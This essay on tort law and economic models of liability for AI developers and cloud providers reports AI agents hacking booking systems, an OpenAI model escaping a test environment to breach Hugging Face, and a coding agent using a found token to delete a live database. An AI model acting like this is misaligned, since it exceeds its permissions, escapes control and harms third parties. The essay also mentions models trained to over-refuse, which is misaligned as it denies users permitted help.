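# Liability rules as incentives for safety practices by cloud providers and AI developers

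## Who can be made to pay when AI causes harm

Liability rules determine who bears the cost when one party's activity injures another. The AI supply chain starts with developers, which train models and release them or sell access to them, and cloud providers, which rent out the computing power to train and run models and often resell access to them. If courts or regulators can make these companies pay for harm, the companies may have a reason to spend more on safety. The strength of that incentive depends on the law, and in the United States most of the relevant law is older than AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* notes that AI-specific legislation is moving slowly at the federal level, which leaves injured people to sue mostly under existing rules.

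### One harm, five parties

Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to book hotel rooms. An agent is a model with access to software tools, so it can log in to websites and run code as well as write text. An employee asks it for forty rooms at a fully booked hotel. The agent exploits a flaw in the hotel's reservation system, cancels other guests' bookings to free the rooms, and corrupts part of the database. The hotel loses a week of business. Something similar has allegedly happened on a small scale. Axios reports that an Australian user asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent hacked the booking system and bumped someone else.

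The travel agency is the deployer, a business that builds an AI model into its own product or operations. The employee is the user. The hotel is a third party, meaning that an AI system has harmed it and it has no contract with any company behind that system. The developer of the model and the cloud provider whose machines run it are further up the supply chain.

The developer can use five safety practices: testing before release, monitoring, access limits, incident response and security. Testing could have shown that the model tends to break into systems when it meets an obstacle, and further training might have reduced that tendency. What the developer can do after release depends on the kind of release (Ramakrishnan 2026, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). Under closed release, customers can use the model only through a website or a programming interface, so the developer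 can watch for suspicious use, reserve some capabilities for verified customers, and suspend accounts. Under open release, anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor or correct it. Weak security can lead to much the same result if a thief copies the weights.

Incident response is easy to overlook in that list, but alerts do little good if staff don't act on them. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to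 stop. OpenAI's agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, which rents out cloud computing.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose four roles for cloud providers: securing the infrastructure, keeping records of who uses it, verifying customers and their activities, and restricting or cutting off service to customers who break the rules. They judge these roles technically feasible because providers already hold billing information and basic data on how customers use the hardware. This information is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from the running of a finished model, and to measure how much computing power each uses, but a provider would need access to the customer's code and data to show what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

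A provider that only rents processors to the travel agency would see that a paying customer was running a model, but its usage data wouldn't show whether the model was booking a room or breaking into a reservation system. The provider could still have checked who the customer was, kept logs that would let the hotel trace the attack, and suspended service once the hotel complained. A provider that resells access to the model itself could also screen requests much as a developer does, because they pass through its own service. Heim and colleagues say less about resellers because they exclude services that sell ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider.

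The deployer decides which accounts the agent may use, which actions need a person's approval, and how much damage a mistake can do. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 case at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from the toolmaker Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It searched other files, found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider, and used it to erase the storage volume that held the live database. A token without permission to delete storage would have prevented the loss, whatever the model did. PocketOS was both the deployer and the main victim, so it had an obvious reason to be careful. When someone else, such as a hotel, bears the damage, the deployer needs another reason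 to be careful, and liability is one possibility.

Users control little beyond their instructions, and the hotel could only have patched its flaw and kept better backups. Such cases are hard because the agent may take a harmful step that the user did not choose and the developer did not foresee. *Acting with AI* (2026) therefore looks to factors that tort lawyers already use in cases about people acting together, including control, authorization, foreseeability, and how far the agent departed from the task.

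### Suing in tort

The hotel would most naturally sue in tort, the part of civil law that lets an injured party sue without a contract. In an ordinary claim, it must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law recognises the damage.

The duty of care is broad for physical injury and property damage. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a general duty of reasonable care toward everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk. The duty is much narrower for purely financial loss, which negligence law covers only in limited circumstances, as Ramakrishnan points out. This difference could decide the hotel's case. If the court treats the corrupted database as damaged property, the hotel has a conventional claim. If it treats the week of lost trade as purely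 financial loss, the claim may fail for lack of a duty against every company in the chain. The degree of control also matters, according to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication. On that point, a cloud provider that only rents out processors has a better defence than the developer or the travel agency.

A court decides whether there was a breach by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable firm would have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts give great weight to safety statutes and industry standards in this comparison. Causation is harder to prove, because the hotel has to connect a missing test or a missed alert at the developer to this intrusion, through a model whose workings are largely opaque. The hotel may never learn which model was involved. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event itself,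 such as a self-driving car running a red light, without examining the underlying data.

How much the hotel must prove depends on the standard of liability. In Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Lior sorts the debate into three camps, one each for negligence, strict liability and product liability.

Under negligence, a party is liable only if it took less than reasonable care. In Ramakrishnan's reading of US law, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. If every company took reasonable care and the agent still broke in, the hotel bears its own loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders.

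Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Lior favours this rule for AI but acknowledges that it is unpopular. American courts apply it mainly to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI could conceivably qualify but note that courts are reluctant to add new activities. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. The choice of liability rule also changes how much care a firm has reason to take, which economists have modelled formally.

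Product liability holds the makers and sellers of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces modern product liability to the arrival of the car, when American courts first let injured drivers and pedestrians sue a manufacturer with whom they had no contract. A product is defective if it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that explodes because of a crack in the glass, if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, or if the maker fails to warn of a hidden risk. Courts hold makers strictly liable for the first kind of defect. For design and warnings, most courts weigh risks against benefits or ask what was reasonable, so the hotel's argument about a badly designed agent would look much like a negligence claim.

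How far product liability applies to AI in the United States is unsettled, and Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Sharkey argues that the scale of possible harm justifies treating AI as a product. From December 2026, a new European Union directive will make it easier to claim for defective commercial software. Whether AI counts as a product matters to cloud providers because product liability extends to every business that sells or distributes a defective product, including retailers. A provider that resells a model might therefore be liable alongside its developer, while one that only rents out hardware has not sold a model. Product liability also requires a sale or distribution, so it does not cover an AI system that a developer uses only within its own company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal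 test, so on that reasoning Hugging Face would have to rely on negligence.

Under product liability law, a developer that supplies the model inside another company's product may be liable for a defective component, as Sharkey notes. Srinivasan (2026), writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, doubts that the rules on components suit AI agents, because courts developed them for parts that a manufacturer selects in advance. One company's agent may pick another company's agent in the middle of a task, creating a combination that nobody specified beforehand.

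### Contracts and accountability duties

Every party in the example except the hotel is tied to the others by contract. The most important terms in these contracts are indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses or legal claims, and liability caps, which limit how much a party must pay. The hotel agreed to neither, so a cap in the agreement between the travel agency and the developer does not reduce what the hotel can claim in court. The terms do affect who ultimately bears the loss. If the hotel wins a million dollars from the agency, the agency will check its contract with the developer to see whether it can recover any of the money. Likewise, a cloud provider whose customers have agreed to indemnify it stands to lose less than the full judgment, provided that the customers can pay.

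Accountability duties are legal duties to audit, document, report or check customers, and they apply whether or not harm has occurred. A regulator enforces them with fines or with orders to change or stop a practice. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets regulators fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions. The hotel receives none of that money, but the duty may still help it in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect judges to treat a breach of safety regulation as powerful evidence of negligence. Compliance, however, does not normally protect a company from being found negligent. A legislature can change this by creating a safe harbour, which protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls ordinary liability the stick and such immunity, offered in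 exchange for outside audits and disclosure, the carrot.

### Several defendants, and an immunity

More than one company may be at fault for the hotel's loss. Under joint and several liability, a court can order any one of the defendants responsible for the same harm to pay all the damages, and that defendant must then recover the others' shares from them. Many US states have limited this rule, so that some or all defendants owe only their own share. Where the rule still applies, it matters most when the deployer is small or bankrupt, because a developer or cloud provider with a minor share of the blame may have to pay all the damages.

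Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. Typically, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit in the course of their work. If the travel agency's employee gave the AI agent reckless instructions, the agency is vicariously liable. Some scholars want to treat the AI agent itself as the employee, but Ramakrishnan sees serious conceptual difficulties in holding developers liable for the "torts" of their models. Srinivasan adds that, in practice, the claimant has to identify a principal who authorized the agent's specific actions, which is hard when agents from several companies hand work to each other.

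Online intermediaries in the United States also have statutory immunity under Section 230. This section of the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, provides that no provider of an interactive computer service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else supplied. The definition of such a service includes any that "enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server", which is broad enough to cover much of cloud computing. The immunity does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information, and plaintiffs could argue that a developer is responsible for text its model composes. It also would not obviously help anyone sued by the hotel, whose complaint is about a break-in rather than publishing. *Agentic AI Part II*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes how plaintiffs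 suing over chatbots have tried to avoid Section 230 by claiming that the product's design is defective.

### What liability is for

The most familiar aim of liability is compensation, which for the hotel means getting its money back. A second aim is deterrence. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and deterrence works if developers and cloud providers adopt safety practices they would otherwise skip. Liability can also bring out information. Sharkey calls this its "information-forcing" role and gives the example of prescription drugs, where lawsuits have uncovered hazards that the regulator did not know about when it approved the drug. Ramakrishnan worries that developers who fear lawsuits will instead investigate and disclose less.

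Liability can achieve one of these aims without the other. An insurer might pay the hotel in full while the travel agency and its suppliers change nothing, which compensates the hotel without deterring anyone. A developer might also double its testing for fear of a lawsuit that nobody ever files. Finding out whether liability makes companies safer therefore requires evidence of deterrence, meaning evidence of what companies did differently. Counts of verdicts and settlements don't provide that. Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, as he says it has in computer security.

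Legal scholars have mostly considered whether developers can be made to pay when AI causes harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues list "cloud compute providers" among the businesses that tort law might usefully govern, but leave them to future work. Ramakrishnan's much longer article describes cloud providers mainly as developers' partners and suppliers of computing power. Much legal writing on advanced AI also sets them aside, so the case for making them pay rests more heavily on general theory and comparisons with other industries.

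## The economic model of liability and care

Much of that general theory rests on a small mathematical model of an accident. The economist John Prather Brown published the basic results in 1973. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) extended them to cover how often people act as well as how carefully. The version below follows a later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005).

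The model has two strangers in it. One of them, the injurer, carries on an activity that may harm the other, the victim, and at first only the injurer can affect the risk. The injurer spends an amount x on care. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident, though each extra dollar lowers it by less than the last. An accident does harm worth H. On average, then, the two of them together bear a cost of

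x + p(x)H

which is the spending on care plus the expected harm. The best level of care, x*, is the one that makes this sum smallest. It normally leaves some risk, because beyond x* another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. For a developer, x might cover testing and monitoring. For a cloud provider it might cover customer checks, activity logs and staff to deal with complaints.

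An injurer that never has to pay for harm bears only its spending on care, x, so it minimizes its costs by spending nothing. Under strict liability, the injurer also bears the expected harm, p(x)H. Its costs then equal the combined costs, so it minimizes them by choosing x*.

Under negligence, the court sets a standard of due care, and an injurer that meets it owes nothing. If the standard is x*, an injurer that complies spends x*, and spending more brings no further protection. If it spends less, it is liable, and its expected cost is x + p(x)H. That sum is at least x* + p(x*)H, which exceeds x*, so the injurer complies.

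Both rules therefore produce the same care, provided that the injurer can pay damages in full, knows how its care affects the risk and considers only average costs. Every victim must also recover their full loss when the injurer is liable and, under negligence, the court must set the standard of care at the right level.

### Four levels of care for an invented harm

The following numbers are invented. A developer must choose one of four safety plans before releasing an agent that could do $100 million of damage to outsiders. The first four columns of figures show each plan's cost, the risk that remains, and what the developer would expect to pay in total with no liability and with strict liability. The strict liability column also shows the combined cost to everyone.

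| Option | Spending on care | Chance of harm | Developer's cost, no liability | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence with the standard at C | Developer's cost, strict liability, half of harms reach judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | 5% | $0 | $5m | $5m | $2.5m |
| B | $1m | 2% | $1m | $3m | $3m | $2m |
| C | $2m | 0.5% | $2m | $2.5m | $2m | $2.25m |
| D | $4m | 0.4% | $4m | $4.4m | $4m | $4.2m |

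Moving from A to B costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm. Moving from B to C costs another $1 million and prevents another $1.5 million. D costs $2 million more than C and prevents only $100,000 more, so C is best even though D is safer.

With no liability, the developer considers only its own spending and picks A. Under strict liability it picks C. It also picks C under negligence, because B would leave it liable and cost it $3 million on average, while C costs $2 million and frees it from liability.

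### Harms that never reach a judgment

Suppose that only half of harms end in a judgment. Expected damages under strict liability halve, and the developer chooses B because it is now cheaper than C. Doubling damages in successful cases restores the original figures, and the developer chooses C again. More generally, if a fraction q of harms leads to payment, multiplying damages by 1/q makes expected damages equal expected harm. But a court would have to know q, which is hard to estimate because some harms go undetected.

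Negligence works slightly better than strict liability in this example when some harms don't end in a judgment, because a developer that meets the standard isn't liable. C is the developer's cheapest option under negligence if more than half of harms end in a judgment, compared with more than two thirds under strict liability.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and direct safety rules: the chance that injurers will escape suit, who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, and administrative cost.

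Injurers can escape liability even when everyone knows about the harm they caused. In one of Shavell's examples, a victim would have to spend 200 to recover a loss of 100, so nobody sues. The injurer therefore has no reason to spend 1 on a precaution that would cut the chance of harm from 100% to 1%. If victims did sue, the precaution would be worth taking, and the total expected cost of precautions, accidents and lawsuits would drop from 100 to 4. A victim deciding whether to sue has no reason to count that benefit, because the accident has already happened.

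Proof of causation is another obstacle. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it more probably than not caused the loss, so liability gives an injurer no reason to be careful if it expects the probability that it caused a loss always to be below 50%. If the hotel could narrow its intruder down to three equally likely models, it would lose against all three developers. A cloud provider's logs might identify which model was responsible. Better record-keeping by cloud providers could therefore strengthen developers' incentives to be careful, whether or not the providers themselves are liable.

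### Activity levels and prices

A party's care level is how much it spends on making each unit of its activity safer, and its activity level is how much of the activity it carries on. Shavell's 1980 article showed that the two standard rules, strict liability and negligence, create equally good incentives for care but different incentives for activity level.

Let z be the number of times the injurer engages in the activity and b(z) its benefit from doing so. The aim is now to maximize b(z) − z(x + p(x)H). Under strict liability, the injurer compares the benefit of engaging in the activity once more with the full cost, x* + p(x*)H. Under negligence, it compares that benefit with x* alone, because a careful injurer does not pay for accidents, so it engages in the activity too often. Shavell's example is a careful driver who goes out on a whim. Each trip puts pedestrians at some risk, but the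 driver will not have to pay for any harm.

In the invented example, suppose releasing the agent with option C is worth $2.2 million to the developer. Under negligence, the release costs the developer $2 million, so it goes ahead. Under strict liability, the developer would bear the full cost of $2.5 million and would not release the agent. For a cloud provider, the activity level is how much computing power it rents out and how many of its customers it knows little about. Under negligence, a provider that carries out every reasonable check has no reason to turn away a type of customer that remains risky after the checks.

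Firms also pass liability on through prices. Under strict liability, taxi fares would include the expected cost of injuries to pedestrians, so people would take fewer taxis. Under negligence, fares would not include that cost.

Liability is less necessary when the victims are the firm's own customers and understand the risk. If diners knew how clean every restaurant was, they would pay less at the dirty ones, and restaurants would clean up without the threat of a lawsuit. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that improves its hygiene cannot charge more for it, so restaurants take too little care. A business choosing a cloud provider may be in a similar position to these less informed diners, since it cannot easily inspect the provider's security. The hotel is worse off than the diners or the business because it is not a customer and so cannot take its business elsewhere.

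### Mistaken courts and careless victims

Strict liability requires a court to observe only the harm and who caused it. Negligence also requires a court to find out how much care the injurer took and calculate how much it should have taken, and the court can get either wrong.

If the court in the invented example mistakenly sets the standard at B, the developer meets it for $1 million and takes no further care. If the court sets it at D instead, complying would cost $4 million, while choosing C and paying for any harm costs $2.5 million, so the developer ignores the standard and chooses C. In this example, a standard that is too lax does more damage than one that is too strict, although a standard only slightly above the best level would lead the developer to take a little too much care.

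Courts may also misjudge what a company did. Shavell shows that, if these errors are not too large, injurers take more care than the standard requires, to leave themselves a margin. Suppose a court would wrongly hold half of the developers that chose C liable. A developer that chose C would then face an extra $250,000 in expected damages, and would be willing to spend $100,000 on paperwork that made such a mistake unlikely, even if the paperwork prevented no accidents.

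Victims can often reduce the risk too. The hotel could have patched its reservation system, but it has no financial reason to if strict liability guarantees it full compensation. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a victim that failed to take due care recovers nothing. A negligence rule gives the hotel a reason to patch even without this defence, because a developer that took due care owes it nothing. If courts set the standards of care correctly, both parties take the right care under either negligence or strict liability with the defence.

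Getting both parties' activity levels right is harder. Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based only on the harm and the parties' care can make both choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. The law therefore has to focus on the party whose activity matters more. When an agent breaks into other people's computers, that is probably the developer, since few people would want potential victims such as hotels to take fewer bookings online. When a user is harmed by relying on a chatbot for medical advice, the user's activity may matter more, which is a point in favour of negligence.

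### Benefits that the developer cannot capture

So far the developer has received all the benefits of its activity. Suppose the release is worth $2.2 million to the developer and another $1 million to people who pay nothing for it, such as researchers who learn from the model. Its total value is then $3.2 million, which exceeds its full cost of $2.5 million. The developer would still not release the model under strict liability, because it compares only its own $2.2 million benefit with the $2.5 million cost, but it would release the model under negligence.

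This is Ramakrishnan's main economic objection to strict liability for developers, and he thinks it is especially strong for models that can do many things. One of his examples is a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the contents. Making the developer pay for every such theft would discourage it from offering good teaching to everyone else. Another is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses the answer to harm themselves, it may train the model to refuse far too often.

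Economists' standard answer is to subsidise the benefits separately. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that strict liability together with subsidies is "the right response in principle" to benefits that spill over to others. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests the same for AI, using tools such as grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the model answers the question about medicine, because a developer with a large grant still saves money by making it refuse. Only a payment for that kind of answer would help, and he doubts that any legislature could design or run such a scheme.

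His reply is convincing about individual capabilities, but the size of the uncaptured benefit also matters. If outsiders gained only $200,000 from the release, its total value would be $2.4 million, less than its full cost, and a negligence rule would allow a release that should not happen. Ramakrishnan offers hypothetical cases and a comparison with vaccines, where he thinks liability has probably driven makers from the market, but neither provides an estimate for AI models.

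Some safety work also has benefits that the developer doesn't capture. Weil acknowledges in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers will underinvest in alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) even if they expect to pay for harm, because competitors benefit from the results without sharing the cost. Strict liability gives a developer reason to prevent only its own accidents.

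### The dispute over negligence and strict liability for AI

In *The Case for AI Liability*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) thinks that negligence leaves out the decisions that matter most. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts likewise to check whether an AI developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling it. Those techniques may not be good enough, so the responsible choice may sometimes be to hold a model back.

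The model supports this reasoning if Weil is right about the courts. If a court cannot observe or evaluate a precaution, it cannot include it in the negligence standard, so negligence liability gives an injurer no reason to take it. Strict liability does give a reason, because the precaution lowers the damages the injurer expects to pay. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be how hard its staff looked for kinds of failure that nobody had yet described.

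Ramakrishnan disputes the premise, arguing that releasing a model despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless, whether or not economists would call it a choice of activity level. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers claim instead that they took reasonable precautions.

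These points show that a court can condemn a release, which goes further than Weil's SUV comparison. But a drug that nobody should take is an easy case. Most AI models are useful to many people and dangerous to a few, and the economic model of activity levels is about smaller decisions, such as whether to serve another million users or release a month earlier. The drug case does not suggest that courts would judge those decisions well.

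Ramakrishnan accepts that injured people may struggle to prove carelessness, and proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury with no other evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. One possible test of a malfunction is whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, as the break-in at the hotel probably would be.

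A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design has a similar trigger, but under the bill careful development is no defence once the plaintiff shows that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the behaviour. Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, a developer that convinces the jury it was careful still pays nothing. So the two proposals differ most where a court has to judge how good the developer's precautions were, which Weil thinks courts will do badly. The doctrine makes it easier to get that question before a jury, and its stronger version puts the burden on the party with the best information, but the doctrine does not make the question easier to answer. The result is close to strict liability if juries hold developers liable after nearly every malfunction, but the standard may be set at B if they accept whatever the industry usually does.

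Ramakrishnan has another argument for negligence that lies outside the basic model, in which damages are the only penalty. Lawsuits about fault expose how a company made its decisions, and he cites research finding that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. If that holds for AI companies, negligence deters more than the table indicates. His own doctrine would lose some of this advantage, because plaintiffs would have less need to investigate the company's conduct. He expects them to investigate anyway, since evidence of bad conduct can increase an award. The early lawsuits against chatbot developers do contain detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

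Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that the law should focus on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. He objects that product liability and strict liability let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. In theory, strict liability pushes the better-informed party to use what it knows. Choi's strongest economic point is that if developers don't know how to prevent a harm at reasonable cost, strict liability only penalizes them.

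In the model, this means the developer doesn't know p(x) and cannot find option C, because nobody has worked out which tests would reduce the risk. Strict liability can still affect the activity level, since a developer that expects to pay for harms it cannot prevent may release less or wait. Choi acknowledges that strict liability remains the better choice for people who think AI is not ready for the public, which is close to Weil's reason for wanting it. The developer also has a reason to run experiments to learn p(x), as long as it expects to benefit from what it learns.

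An older argument than Choi's draws the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of a 1980 article by the economist Mario Rizzo, describes his view that tort law cannot achieve efficiency in a world of uncertain technological change. Rizzo concluded that courts should prefer strict liability for this reason.

Choi thinks courts should perhaps judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by "customary care", or what practitioners actually do, because AI practices are still changing quickly. Expert witnesses would have to explain industry practice in public, and courts could still punish obviously unacceptable conduct. In the invented example, this would probably rule out A. But if every developer chooses B, B is the custom, and the standard gives none of them a reason to move to C. Ordinary negligence is stricter on this point, because a court can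 find that a whole industry has been careless.

It is also unclear how much any of these rules would affect what engineers do. The model treats a firm as a single decision-maker that minimises its costs. In practice, whether an engineer runs one more test depends on how managers pass on the pressure of the company's vicarious liability. Choi warns that companies may respond by outsourcing more of the work to avoid responsibility for it.

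Applying these arguments to cloud providers takes some extrapolation. Weil's point about invisible care looks weaker for a provider that only rents out processors, because a court can fairly easily check whether the provider verified a customer, kept logs and acted on a complaint. The argument about uncaptured benefits looks stronger, because the same processors serve hospitals, banks and universities, and the provider cannot tell in advance which customer will cause harm. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have refused to hold makers of sound components strictly liable for defective products that others build with them, partly because the makers could not insure against every possible use. Rented computing power has even more possible uses than most components. Both considerations favour negligence over strict liability for such providers, although a negligence rule would still leave them free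 to rent out too much capacity to risky customers.

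## Insolvency, catastrophic harm and the incentive not to know

The developer in the four-option example could pay for the $100 million of damage its agent might do, but many real companies couldn't. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this weakens incentives. An injurer with $30,000 has no more reason to fear a judgment for $100,000 than one for $30,000, since either would take everything it has.

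### A developer with too little money

The table shows what each safety plan would cost the developer on average if it had only $60 million or $30 million to lose. As before, plan B costs $1 million and leaves a 2% chance of harm, while plan C, the negligence standard, costs $2 million and leaves a 0.5% chance.

| Option | $60m, strict liability | $60m, negligence | $30m, strict liability | $30m, negligence |
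|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3m | $3m | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| B | $2.2m | $2.2m | $1.6m | $1.6m |
| C | $2.3m | $2m | $2.15m | $2m |
| D | $4.24m | $4m | $4.12m | $4m |

With $60 million, the developer chooses B under strict liability and C under negligence. With $30 million, it chooses A under both.

Negligence works better than strict liability when a developer's assets are limited, because a developer that meets the standard has no risk of paying damages, while under strict liability extra care only makes payment less likely. Moving from B to C costs $1 million. For a developer with $60 million, the move reduces expected damages by $900,000 under strict liability, which is less than it costs, and by $1.2 million under negligence. Strict liability leads to C only if the developer has more than about $67 million, and negligence only if it has more than $50 million. Below $50 million, the developer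 makes the same choice under both rules, which is B if it has more than about $33 million and A if it has less.

A developer that has $60 million and owes $100 million pays only 60% of its liability, the same share it would pay on average if 40% of the harms it caused never ended in a judgment. Courts can make up for missed cases by multiplying damages, but a larger award recovers nothing more from a company that has no money left.

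Negligence loses some of its advantage when courts make mistakes. If they wrongly held half of the developers that chose C liable, the developer would need about $57 million before it chose C. Shavell's ranking of the two rules also depends on treating care as effort rather than money. If care costs money, part of what a company spends on it would otherwise have gone to its victims in a bankruptcy, so the company doesn't bear the full cost. On that assumption, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds more care under strict liability than under negligence, and Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* also concludes that negligence may produce less care. In the example, the effect lowers the cost of B under strict liability by only $20,000 and changes no decision, but it could matter for a start-up that spends much of its capital on safety.

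Strict liability is also less effective at controlling activity levels when a developer can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a release is worth $2.3 million to the developer. A developer that can pay in full faces a cost of $2.5 million, so it holds back. One with only $60 million faces a cost of $2.2 million, so it goes ahead with option B, even though the full cost is $3 million when harm that nobody pays for is included. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

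### Who could pay

Large cloud providers could pay for most harms. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had operating income of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $11.12 billion from Google Cloud, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that rate, Alphabet earns $100 million in under six hours. But it could not easily absorb a trillion-dollar disaster. It has already promised others $1.08 trillion, in commitments stretching past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

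At least one leading developer is now also very rich. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's filing to go public. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) points out that only Google and Berkshire Hathaway, among non-bank companies, had more cash at the end of June. The $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) mostly reflects an accounting change in the value of notes the company had issued.

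Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are a bigger worry for future victims. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, uses $441 billion. Either figure is several times Anthropic's cash. The suppliers include Amazon and Google, so if Anthropic failed, cloud providers might compete with injured people for its remaining assets.

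Small deployers are at the other extreme. A travel agency might have only a few months' cash and some office furniture, so compensating a hotel for a week of lost business could bankrupt it. A small company that rents out processors bought with borrowed money may also have little left to compensate victims.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem at catastrophic scale with a developer that has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion in harm. The probability of that harm is 2% without precautions. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the probability to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, for a total expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would give it a significant incentive to adopt the advanced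 and comprehensive programmes.

His numbers support this only for the advanced programme. If that were the legal standard, complying would cost $50 million and be a better choice for the company than the basic programme. But eliminating a 2% risk of losing everything saves a company with $5 billion at most $100 million, so it wouldn't spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme, even though that is by far the best choice for society. The company would need more than $30 billion for the comprehensive programme to be worth buying under negligence, and more than $37.5 billion under strict liability. Anthropic's cash is well above both figures, so either rule might work for a company that rich in this case.

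Neither strict liability nor negligence deters much if the harm runs to trillions of dollars. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either loss would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to prefer the safer release. Negligence gives it some reason, because a jury might excuse the more careful choice, and the company's lawyers can make that argument to its managers. A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophes on the ground that no victim, deployer or insurer could absorb the losses, but strict liability by itself deters least when harm is that large.

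Shavell considers several remedies. One is compulsory insurance, though it can reduce care if insurers cannot observe what their customers do. Another is a minimum asset requirement, but it shuts out some companies that ought to operate. If a chemical plant could cause millions in losses but causes only $100,000 on average, a $2 million requirement would exclude owners who would willingly pay the $100,000. The law can also extend liability to a richer party with control over the injurer. A large cloud provider has the money but less complete control, since it can cut off a customer but often cannot tell whether the customer ran a safety test. Criminal penalties can deter managers whose company has no assets left to lose.

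### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. Weil would therefore make developers pay earlier, by adding punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

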